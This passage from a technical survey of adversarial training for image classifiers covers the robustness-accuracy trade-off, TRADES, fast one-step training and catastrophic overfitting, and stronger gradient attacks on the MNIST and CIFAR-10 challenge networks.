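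They tested whether clean accuracy falls only because the network never trains on clean images. Making half of each batch clean raised clean accuracy at ε = 8 to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%, so the trade-off remained. They also found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when training images are scarce, particularly on MNIST, where it works like other forms of data augmentation. As the training set grew, this benefit disappeared and adversarial training began to reduce clean accuracy.

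To explain the cost, they built an artificial classification task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and two kinds of features:

```
x_1 = y with probability p, and −y otherwise
x_2, ..., x_(d+1): independent, normal, with mean ηy and variance 1
```

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the first feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of each of the other 10,000 features matches the label only 51.2% of the time, but averaging them cancels most of the noise. The average has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier judged only on clean accuracy should rely on the average.

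Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06. This is far too little to reverse the first feature, which is either 1 or −1, but it is enough to move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 on the right side to 0.03 on the wrong side. The classifier that uses the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

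Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier in this setting with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), which is 19δ for p = 0.95. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19% for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy, and at most 76% for one with 96%.

The reason is that attacked examples of one label look exactly like rare clean examples of the other. In 5% of clean examples, the first feature points to the wrong label and the weak features to the right one. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so in at least four-fifths of them it must side with the weak features. The attacker takes the 95% of examples in which the first feature is right and reverses the weak ones. The classifier cannot tell the result from those rare clean examples, so it sides with the weak features again, and this time they are wrong. It gets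 at most a fifth of the 95% right, which is 19%. (The remaining 5% of attacked examples cannot raise the bound.)

More data would not help, because the bound holds even for a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution. Adversarial training finds the robust solution here. In a linear classifier, a positive weight w on a weak feature adds ηw to the correct score on average, but an attacker can subtract 2ηw. The weight therefore lowers the average score under attack, so training on the worst case reduces the weight to zero.

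Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real images by training linear classifiers to tell MNIST 5s from 7s. The classifier trained in the ordinary way gave weight even to pixels only faintly correlated with the label, while the one trained adversarially at ε = 0.2 used only pixels above a certain correlation. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean training images from 98.4% to 94.1%. On the test set, the reported accuracy of the adversarially trained classifier is 70.05% on clean images and 74.65% under attack. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under attack cannot be higher than clean accuracy.

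They also found that adversarially trained deep networks respond to different features from ordinary ones. Their loss gradients follow edges and other visible structure, and PGD with a very large perturbation limit changes a picture into one that a person might assign to the other class. This may be why images made against one adversarially trained network transfer so well to another. In the 2017 experiments, such images lowered the accuracy of a second PGD-trained wide network to 64.2%, while an ordinarily trained one kept 79.7% accuracy on the same images.

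### Choosing a point on the trade-off with TRADES

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split the errors that a network makes under attack into clean error and boundary error. Boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an allowed change to move them across. The 2017 wide network's 54.2% error under 20-step PGD consists of 12.7% clean error and 41.5% boundary error.

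Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

```
minimise over θ:   E(x,y) [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ in S of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]
```

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The first term is the ordinary training loss on clean images. The second compares the network's output on the attacked image with its output on the clean image, without using the label. In practice this comparison is usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ (*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, 2020). Standard adversarial training instead compares the output on the attacked image with the label.

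The change also affects where the attack starts. At the clean image, the two answers are identical, so the difference between them is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. An attack that started there would never move, so Zhang and colleagues start it from the clean image plus a small amount of random noise.

The weight 1/λ sets how much clean accuracy the trainer is willing to give up for stability. Near zero, TRADES becomes ordinary training. If the weight is very large, the cheapest solution is a network that gives the same answer to every image, since its second term is always zero. On CIFAR-10 with a residual network of 18 layers and a limit of 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale (about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale), they measured:

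| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Each further point of robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 gains about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, while raising it from 3 to 5 gains only about half a point for each point lost. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack by 4.6 points and reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

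Zhang and colleagues also compared TRADES with the 2017 method on a wide residual network. They report 87.3% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy for the 2017 method. TRADES reached 88.6% and 49.1% with a weight of 1, and 84.9% and 56.6% with a weight of 6. Running the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered these robust figures by only about 0.2 points. With a weight of 1, TRADES beats the older method on both measures, which suggests that part of the 2017 method's loss of clean accuracy was avoidable. However, its 1.3-point lead on clean images is smaller than the 1.8-point difference between the 87.3% reported for the 2017 method and the 85.5% reached by their own reimplementation of it. With a weight of 6, TRADES gains 9.6 points of robust accuracy over the 2017 method but loses 2.4 points of clean accuracy, so this setting does not show that the earlier loss was avoidable.

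### Whether the conflict is inherent

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that the conflict is not inherent in datasets such as CIFAR-10. In their view, arguments for an inevitable trade-off depend on classes that overlap or lie very close together. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, introduce their method with points on a line divided into segments of length ε, where the label alternates from one segment to the next. A perfectly accurate classifier has a boundary within ε of every point, so an attacker can always cross one. But crossing it also changes the point's true label, so the conflict in this example comes more from a badly chosen limit on the attack than from robustness itself.

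Yang and colleagues tested whether real classes are this close by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.212 between training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image, or about 54 and 56 on the 0 to 255 scale. An attacker with a limit of 8 can change each pixel value by less than a sixth of either distance. On MNIST the smallest distance was 0.737, more than twice the limit of 0.3 used in 2017.

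They then proved that if every two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to every change of size up to r. This classifier picks the class nearest to the image. An unaltered image is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A change of size r can increase the first distance to at most r and reduce the others to no less than r, so no other class is closer than the correct one.

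The proof is sound, but it requires the distance to every possible image in a class, and the CIFAR-10 training set has only 5,000 images per class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation between finite sets of images does not guarantee separation between the full classes, but they consider it good reason to expect high accuracy and robustness on the existing test sets.

The distance between sampled images cannot settle whether robustness and accuracy conflict on CIFAR-10. The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues provably has this conflict, yet it would pass the same test. Its examples have 10,000 noisy features, so any two are very likely to differ by a large amount in at least one of them. Among 50,000 examples, even the closest pair with different labels would probably be more than 4 apart, while the attacker needs only 0.06.

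Even when a robust classifier exists, it may not be possible to learn one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves a "No Free Robustness" theorem for a constructed family of tasks. In each task, one fragile feature always reveals the label, so a linear classifier can reach 100% clean accuracy. Other features are robust and also determine the label, but through a rule the learner must discover. Every task in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, but every learning algorithm achieves less than 51% robust accuracy on average.

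The argument for an inherent conflict shows only that some distribution forces the trade-off, and nobody has shown that CIFAR-10 is such a distribution. People recognise photographs accurately even when pixels change slightly, which suggests that classification can be both robust and accurate for many tasks of this kind. Tsipras and colleagues respond that networks already outscore people on some benchmarks, perhaps because they use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a robust network might lose only the last few points of accuracy, which depend on those features.

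Changes that improve both clean and robust accuracy provide more useful evidence. Yang and colleagues found that the most robust training methods, including standard adversarial training and TRADES, left large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed these gaps for TRADES and improved both clean and robust test accuracy. The 2017 networks fit this account, since the wide one had nearly perfect training results and improved on the narrow one in both clean and robust test accuracy. So at least some of the loss of clean accuracy comes from poor generalisation. It is unknown how much of the loss, if any, would remain with ideal training.

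### How large the cost is across published defences

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated the difference between the two for 186 networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Of these, 98 are CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ limit of 8, published between 2018 and 2024. Their mean clean accuracy is 87.5%.

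The size of the gap depends heavily on the comparison. The mean gap is 12.0 points against the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which has 99.5% accuracy. But that classifier may have a much better architecture, so part of the gap may not come from adversarial training. Bunzel also compared 96 of the 98 models with ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture, which reduced the mean gap to 7.6 points. For the 41 models with an exact match, the mean gap was 7.9 points, the same as the difference between the two wide networks of 2017.

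Even the matched comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training as cleanly as Bunzel claims. The ordinary accuracies come from published papers and code collections, with different training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks used extra data. In 55 of the 96 matches, the ordinary network is a stand-in. For example, one popular robust architecture has 70 layers and is 16 times the standard width, while its stand-in has 40 layers and is 8 times the standard width. An ordinary network of the full size would probably be more accurate, so these matches likely understate the loss of ordinary accuracy.

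This particularly affects the smallest matched gap on CIFAR-10, which is 0.11 points. That gap is for MixedNUTS, a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, and the comparison uses that smaller stand-in. Among exact matches, the gaps range from 2.2 to 15.8 points.

The loss of ordinary accuracy also varies with the task and the limit. The mean matched gap is 3.5 points for CIFAR-10 networks that defend against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, which Bunzel considers a weaker threat. It is 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes instead of ten, under the same ℓ∞ limit of 8. However, the ten CIFAR-10 networks with the highest robust accuracy at that limit average 93.7% on clean images, 6.2 points above the mean of all 98.

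## Training on one-step attacks

Mądry and colleagues also trained their two CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM images instead of PGD images. The resulting robustness did not extend to PGD at all. The last column gives the average loss on the attacked training images.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |

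Both networks classify more images correctly after an FGSM attack than before it. Mądry and colleagues call this label leaking, a term from the ImageNet experiments of Kurakin and colleagues. FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so the pattern it adds to an image depends on that label, and a network can learn to recognise the pattern. For example, if FGSM always raised certain pixels in frogs and lowered those pixels in ships, the network could tell frogs from ships by the attack alone. The pattern is also present at test time, because the test attack uses the correct label too. Clean images do not contain it, and PGD, which recomputes its direction at every step, need not produce the same pattern.

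With FGSM training, the wide network reached a training loss of 0.00557, about a quarter of the 0.0218 that the same architecture reached with PGD training. The lower loss doesn't show that FGSM training gives a better defence, because it covers only the one point that FGSM reaches for each image, and the loss elsewhere in the allowed set can be far higher. At smaller perturbation limits, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar images, so FGSM can be a reasonable attack to train on.

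### The cost of PGD training and the "free" alternative

Researchers kept returning to one-step training because PGD training needs an extra gradient computation for every attack step. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019) found that seven-step PGD training of a wide network on CIFAR-10 took 5,418 minutes (almost four days), while ordinary training took 780 minutes. Other groups had used 53 and 128 graphics processors for adversarial training on ImageNet.

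Shafahi and colleagues removed nearly all of the extra cost by using each gradient computation twice. To compute the gradient for the weights, a backward pass works from the loss through the layers to the first one. Continuing it to the pixels costs little more, and gives the gradient that an attacker needs. One backward pass supplies only one attack step, so their method trains on the same batch m times in a row:

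```
δ = 0
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    repeat m times:
        in one backward pass, compute
            g_θ = gradient of the average loss L(θ, x + δ, y)
                  with respect to θ
            g_x = gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to x
        θ = θ - η · g_θ
        δ = δ + ε · sign(g_x), clipped to [-ε, ε]
```

The method keeps δ when it moves to the next batch, so each new image starts with a change made for a different image. To hold the total cost constant, Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of passes over the dataset by m. They tested the networks with 20-step PGD and ten random restarts at ε = 8:

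| Training | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.4% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 40.7% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.3% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 45.9% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.5% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training matches the robustness of PGD training in about a seventh of the time, but its clean accuracy is 1.3 points lower. Across five runs at this setting, robustness and clean accuracy each varied by only about 0.2 points.

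### One step from a random start

Free training takes full steps of size ε, just as FGSM does, yet its networks resist PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, looked for the difference and settled on the starting point. FGSM starts at the original image, while free training starts from whatever change the previous batch left behind. A change made for other images is unlikely to be a good starting point in itself, so they guessed that any non-zero start would do. Their method draws a random one:

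```
for each image x_i with label y_i:
    δ = random shift, each pixel uniform in [-ε, ε]
    g = gradient of L(θ, x_i + δ, y_i) with respect to δ
    δ = δ + α · sign(g), clipped to [-ε, ε]
update θ on the images x_i + δ
```

This is PGD training with K = 1 and a large step. It needs two gradient computations per batch, about twice the work of ordinary training. Wong and colleagues also borrowed two general techniques from DAWNBench, a competition in fast training. One is a learning rate that rises steadily from zero and then falls, which reduces the number of passes over the data from hundreds to tens. The other is arithmetic at half the usual precision.

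The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results for an 18-layer residual network at ε = 8, with both techniques applied to every method. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training | Starting point | Step size | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Original image | 8 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| One step | Previous batch's change | 8 | 86.0% | 42.4% | 12.2 |
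| One step | Random | 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| One step | Random | 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| One step | Random | 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | Previous batch's change | 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | – | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

With a step of 10, the random start raises accuracy under PGD from zero to 46.1%. This is about the same as the wide 2017 network's 45.8%, although Wong and colleagues used a smaller network and a stronger attack. In their table, PGD training with the same techniques is 4.6 points more robust and loses only 1.3 points of clean accuracy, which does not support their conclusion that one-step training with a random start is as effective as PGD training.

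The single step also accounts for less of the speed-up than the headline figures suggest. On the same hardware, the original 2017 training code took 4,966 minutes. The smaller network and faster training schedule cut PGD training to 69 minutes, making it 72 times faster, and replacing PGD with one step made training another five to six times faster. Training only until the network reached 45% robust accuracy took 6.3 minutes with the one-step method and 17.5 minutes with PGD.

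On MNIST, Wong and colleagues could check the result without relying on an attack. They trained small networks at ε = 0.3 and used an exact solver to prove, for each image, whether any change within a limit of 0.1 could cause a misclassification. The solver confirmed 96.8% robust accuracy for one-step training and 96.7% for PGD training. PGD attacks at the same limit had given 97.5% and 97.7%, so they missed vulnerabilities in at most about 1% of images. The exact calculation would have taken too long at the full limit of 0.3, where the one-step network had 88.8% accuracy under PGD attacks and the PGD-trained one had 89.9%.

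The details of the random start matter a lot. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues tried a randomised FGSM with a restricted random start and a step of half the limit. When Wong and colleagues trained ten MNIST networks this way, robust accuracy averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36.1 points, so some runs must have worked fairly well while others failed almost completely. With a uniform start over the whole allowed set and a full step, robust accuracy averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation of only 0.75 points.

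### Catastrophic overfitting

The networks with 0.0% accuracy under PGD had been more robust earlier in training. Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training first produces a reasonably robust network, which then loses all of its robustness to PGD within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass over the training data). They called this catastrophic overfitting. It happens much faster than robust overfitting, the gradual decline in robust test accuracy that can also affect PGD training.

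*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracks one such collapse on the CIFAR-10 test set, with an 18-layer residual network and ε = 8. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so a single step was almost as good an attack as many steps.

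They traced the change to the shape of the loss. FGSM finds the exact worst allowed change if the loss gradient is the same everywhere in the allowed set. To measure how close a network comes to this, they computed the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the allowed set around it. This gradient alignment is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. During the collapse, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

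A one-pixel example shows how FGSM can fail when the loss is curved. Suppose the attacker can change the pixel by at most 8, and raising it by δ gives a loss of 0.2 + δ(8 − δ)/8. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM raises the pixel by the full 8, where the loss is 0.2 again. PGD with steps of 2 moves to δ = 2 and then to δ = 4, where the slope is zero and the loss peaks at 2.2. Training on the FGSM image would leave out the image with the highest loss.

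The collapse probably proceeds as follows:

1. Early in training the loss is nearly linear around each image, so FGSM finds nearly the worst change, and training on it gives real robustness.
2. Each weight update lowers the loss at the point where FGSM ends. It can do this by lowering the loss over the whole allowed set, or by bending the loss so that only this end point is low.
3. Once the loss has bent far enough, the gradient at the original image no longer leads to the worst change. The FGSM images become easy to classify, and the training loss falls.
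4. Further training on these easy images does nothing to remove the peaks elsewhere in the allowed set, where PGD can still find them.

Wong and colleagues had found a sign of such peaks. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, many pixel changes ended between zero and the limit, whereas on a robust network most ended near the limit.

The first step depends on the network starting out nearly linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that gradient alignment is at least 0.5, and close to 1 for small perturbation limits, in a randomly initialised network with one convolutional layer and very many filters and image patches. Gradient alignment in their residual network started at 0.85.

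Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in a small network. They reproduced it in one with a single convolutional layer of four filters, trained at ε = 10. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. On an unaltered image its output was mostly below zero, so the ReLU units after it were off, but a little random noise switched nearly half of them on and changed the gradient completely. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. They could not find individual filters responsible for the overfitting in deep networks.

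Stopping training early preserves some of the robustness. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one training batch to detect the collapse, and kept the network from just before it. When they trained with FGSM started from the original image, this gave 38.9% accuracy under PGD instead of zero, but clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training had ended too soon.

### What the random start contributes

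Wong and colleagues thought the random start helps by making the training images more varied. Plain FGSM changes nearly every pixel's value by exactly ε, up or down, and a network might become robust only to changes of that size. With a random start, some changes also fall between −ε and ε.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by making all the pixel changes in PGD training the same size. They ran ten-step PGD, then set each pixel change to the nearer of −ε and ε before training on the image. The network reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training and 0.0% for FGSM. Changes of exactly ε are therefore good enough to train on, as long as a multi-step attack determines their signs.

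Their own explanation is that the random start makes the change smaller. Take ε = 8 and a step of 10. A pixel shift begins anywhere between −8 and 8, and a step upwards takes it to between 2 and 18, which the clipping reduces to at most 8. It ends at 8 with a probability of 62.5% and otherwise somewhere between 2 and 8. The root-mean-square shift is 7.1, while FGSM always moves a pixel by 8. Their general formula for the mean squared shift per pixel is

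```
ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)
```

The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the change's length, so this modest reduction cuts the error by about a fifth. The formula also explains why training fails with a step of 16. At that step, α = 2ε and the mean squared shift is ε², the same as for FGSM, so the advantage disappears.

If the length of the change is what matters, FGSM with a shorter step should work without any randomness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks on FGSM from the original image with a step of 7 and got 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for a full step of 8, all with early stopping. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) likewise reports no catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 with a step of 4. In the one-pixel example, a step of 7 ends at a loss of 1.08 instead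 of 0.2, so the training loss would reflect at least part of the peak.

A shorter change only raises the limit at which training collapses. With the settings that Wong and colleagues recommend, the random start increases the highest limit at which one-step training works on CIFAR-10 from 6 to 9, but at 10 robust accuracy is again zero. At ε = 16, early stopping gives 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training. Free training and two-step PGD training also collapse, though at higher limits than FGSM. On ImageNet at ε = 6, the random start seemed to do harm, since training collapsed after three epochs with it but not without it. This may be chance, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the runs with different random seeds.

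They also left the random start out of their PGD training because it had not helped on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The random start therefore seems to matter much less when the training attack takes many steps.

### Remedies

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalises the curvature directly. It adds to the FGSM training loss the term

```
λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇x L(θ, x, y), ∇x L(θ, x + r, y) ) ]
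```

where r is a random allowed change and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The term is zero when the two gradients point the same way. With it, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at any limit they tried, including 24 and 32, or in runs of up to 200 epochs. Clean accuracy was the same as with ten-step PGD training and robust accuracy came close to it. They chose λ using test images, which may flatter the results slightly.

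The penalty makes FGSM training about three times slower because it requires differentiating a gradient. Training then takes roughly six times as long as ordinary training, compared with eight times for seven-step PGD, so most of the time saving that motivated one-step training is lost.

*Make Some Noise* (2022) proposes a remedy called N-FGSM that needs less computation, since adding noise requires no extra gradients. It also starts from a noisy image, but treats the noise as data augmentation instead of as part of the attack, and the noise may range beyond ε. This design is hard to reconcile with the idea that random starts help by making changes smaller, since wider noise can increase the total distance from the original image.

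Other methods start the single step from a change stored on an earlier visit to the same image. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* reports that these image-specific starting points give better robustness than random ones but require more memory. For CIFAR-10, such a method would store about 154 million pixel changes. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) also focuses on improving the starting point, noting that a random one does not prevent the collapse.

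Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, reports that one-step training with a random start collapses at the ninth epoch when ε = 16. Lin connects the start of the collapse to "abnormal" adversarial examples, for which the attack step fails to mislead the classifier. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them, and suppressing them can prevent the collapse. This account is close to the third and fourth steps above but adds this feedback. Lin also attributes the collapse to shortcuts in the network that give only apparent robustness, and disrupts them by perturbing the weights during training.

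Lin also argues that catastrophic, robust and ordinary overfitting share a cause, which is that the network memorises particular training patterns too strongly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had concluded that catastrophic and robust overfitting are distinct, because GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting but longer training still slightly reduced robustness on test images. Both views can be right if memorisation contributes to both kinds of overfitting and the curved loss is specific to catastrophic overfitting.

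Resistance to catastrophic overfitting is still a standard test for fast training methods. *SORA* (2026), which uses second-order attacks in fast adversarial training, includes plain FGSM training among its baselines to compare how well methods overcome this overfitting.

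## Stronger attacks within the training limit

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient attack finds significantly higher losses than PGD. If they were right, other gradient attacks should not lower their accuracy figures by much. Two public challenges, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, tested this.

### The evidence for the conjecture

The main evidence is the experiment with 100,000 random starts for each of five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. Every run continued until the loss stopped rising. The final losses formed tight clusters with no outliers on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and were much lower on the adversarially trained ones. In a separate set of 20 runs per image, the loss rose similarly each time and levelled off after a few steps.

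The runs ended at widely separated points, with angles close to 90 degrees between the final changes. Some changes pointed away from the gradient at the original image, so a single step along that gradient could not have found them. The allowed set around an image therefore seems to contain many separate peaks of nearly the same height, and an attacker gains little by moving from one to another.

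Mądry and colleagues compared this with cryptography, where a cipher has to withstand only attackers with a feasible amount of computing time. Nearly all optimisation in machine learning uses gradients, so they considered resistance to gradient attacks a similar and natural goal. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist, but thought gradient methods would rarely find them.

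The 100,000 runs are strong evidence that plain PGD rarely if ever reaches a much higher loss from a random start. If one start in 10,000 led to a much higher local maximum, the chance of never seeing it in 100,000 runs would be about 0.005%. The runs are weaker evidence about attacks that choose their starting points differently or maximize a different loss, and they cover very few images.

### The MNIST challenge

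In June 2017, Mądry and colleagues published the code for an MNIST network trained with the same method, kept its weights secret and asked for attacks with a limit of 0.3. While the weights were secret, only transfer attacks were possible. The best one used AdvGAN, a neural network trained to generate adversarial images, and reduced accuracy to 92.76%. PGD against three adversarially trained copies of the network reduced it to 93.54%.

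They released the weights in October 2017 and kept a list of white-box attacks until May 2022. These are some of the entries:

| Attack | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Gradient attack on the best target class | May 2018 | 88.85% |
| MultiTargeted | August 2019 | 88.36% |
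| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| PGD with output-diversified starts | February 2020 | 88.13% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

Running PGD from 50 starts instead of one fooled the network on 290 more images. New attacks over almost four years fooled it on only another 162. AdvGAN, which had no access to the weights, did nearly as well as a single white-box run of PGD.

These results support the conjecture if "PGD" means PGD with many restarts. A single run is much less reliable, since it found only 748 of the 1,200 errors that the best listed attack found. Mądry and colleagues never said how large a "significantly" better result must be, so the challenge cannot strictly refute their conjecture.

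### The CIFAR-10 challenge

The corresponding CIFAR-10 challenge had a limit of 8. Twenty steps of PGD left the network with 47.04% accuracy, and ten restarts reduced this to 45.21%. In August 2018, an entry called the Distributionally Adversarial Attack lowered accuracy to 44.71%. Later attacks, described below, lowered it to 43.99%.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls a total of about three points below the result of a single PGD run, compared with 4.5 points on MNIST. Measured from the result of PGD with restarts, the CIFAR-10 fall is 1.2 points. For both of Mądry and colleagues' networks, stronger attacks caused some additional errors but left most of the measured robustness in place.

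### Attacking one wrong class at a time

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) described MultiTargeted, an attack that addresses a weakness of the margin loss. This loss always uses the highest-scoring wrong class, so PGD may spend a whole run on a class whose score can never exceed the correct one's.

For example, suppose the attacker can shift a single pixel by δ, between −0.3 and 0.3, and there are two wrong classes, A and B. The logit of A minus that of the correct class is −0.5 + δ, and for B the difference is −0.5 − 2δ. No allowed shift makes the model predict A, because A's difference reaches only −0.2, at δ = 0.3, but δ = −0.3 raises B's difference to 0.1 and makes the model predict B.

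But A is ahead of B for every positive δ. A run that starts there moves to δ = 0.3 and stops at an image that the network still classifies correctly. Half of all random starts fail this way, so two restarts succeed 75% of the time. MultiTargeted instead makes one run against A and one against B, and the run against B succeeds from any start.

Gowal and colleagues measured how often this matters on a million randomly generated linear classifiers with three classes. When a successful change existed, PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time, and the rate was 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was reachable. MultiTargeted always finds such a change on a linear classifier if it makes at least one run per wrong class and the allowed set is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). The difference between two logits is then linear, so gradient steps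 cannot get stuck below its maximum.

This guarantee does not extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues constructed examples in which plain PGD does better. Results on the challenge networks were also mixed. On MNIST, with 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts per image, a carefully tuned version of plain PGD was slightly stronger, leaving 88.21% accuracy compared with 88.36% for MultiTargeted. On CIFAR-10, with 180 restarts, MultiTargeted was stronger, leaving 44.03% compared with 44.51% for PGD.

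The tuned PGD result is perhaps the best evidence for the conjecture on MNIST, because it came within 21 images of the best attack ever listed. But it took up to 1.8 million gradient steps per image. Gowal and colleagues found that the usual fixed step of about ε/10 along the sign of the gradient was suboptimal on every dataset and network they had tested over the previous year. They generally started instead with the margin loss, the Adam optimiser and a step size that shrinks during the run.

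### Starting from different outputs

*Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) kept PGD but changed where it starts. An adversarially trained network learns to give nearly the same output throughout the allowed set. Random starts that differ a lot in their pixels may therefore have almost identical logits, and PGD may follow similar paths from all of them.

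Before each PGD run, their method draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class. It then takes a few gradient steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits:

```
draw w_c uniformly from [-1, 1] for each class c
x' = random point in the allowed set
repeat 2 times:
    g  = gradient of (sum over c of w_c · logit_c(x')) with respect to x'
    x' = x' + ε · sign(g), clipped to the allowed set
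run PGD from x'
```

One draw might push an image towards "cat" and away from "ship", and the next might do the reverse. The attack does not use the correct label until PGD begins.

Tashiro and colleagues measured the effect with ten starts on each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, using an adversarially trained 18-layer residual network. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance between pairs of starts and between pairs of results, and the average cosine between their loss gradients.

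| Points compared | Pixel distance | Logit distance | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 1.42 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Output-diversified starts | 2.18 | 6.41 | 0.67 |
| PGD results from random starts | 1.15 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| PGD results from output-diversified starts | 1.30 | 1.09 | 0.88 |

Given these figures, the tightly clustered losses may have another explanation. On this network, PGD runs from random starts ended closer together than they began, and their gradients still pointed in nearly the same direction. Many of the runs may therefore repeat much of the same search, in which case 100,000 of them would be less informative than 100,000 different attempts.

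On the two challenge networks, the new starts lowered accuracy only modestly, from 90.31% to 90.06% on MNIST and from 46.03% to 44.32% on CIFAR-10, with 20 restarts each. More steps and tuned settings lowered it further, to 88.13% and 43.99%. The CIFAR-10 result needed 3,200 gradient steps per image, compared with 180,000 for MultiTargeted.

The difference was much larger for some other defences, such as feature scattering (Zhang and Wang, 2019), which generates training images by changing the network's internal features without using the label. A single PGD run left this network with 59.69% accuracy. Twenty random restarts lowered this only to 56.49%, which would have made the network's robustness look well tested, but 20 output-diversified starts lowered it to 39.52%. All three attacks used gradients and the same margin loss, so the conjecture fails for this network.

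### Logit pairing and the value of restarts

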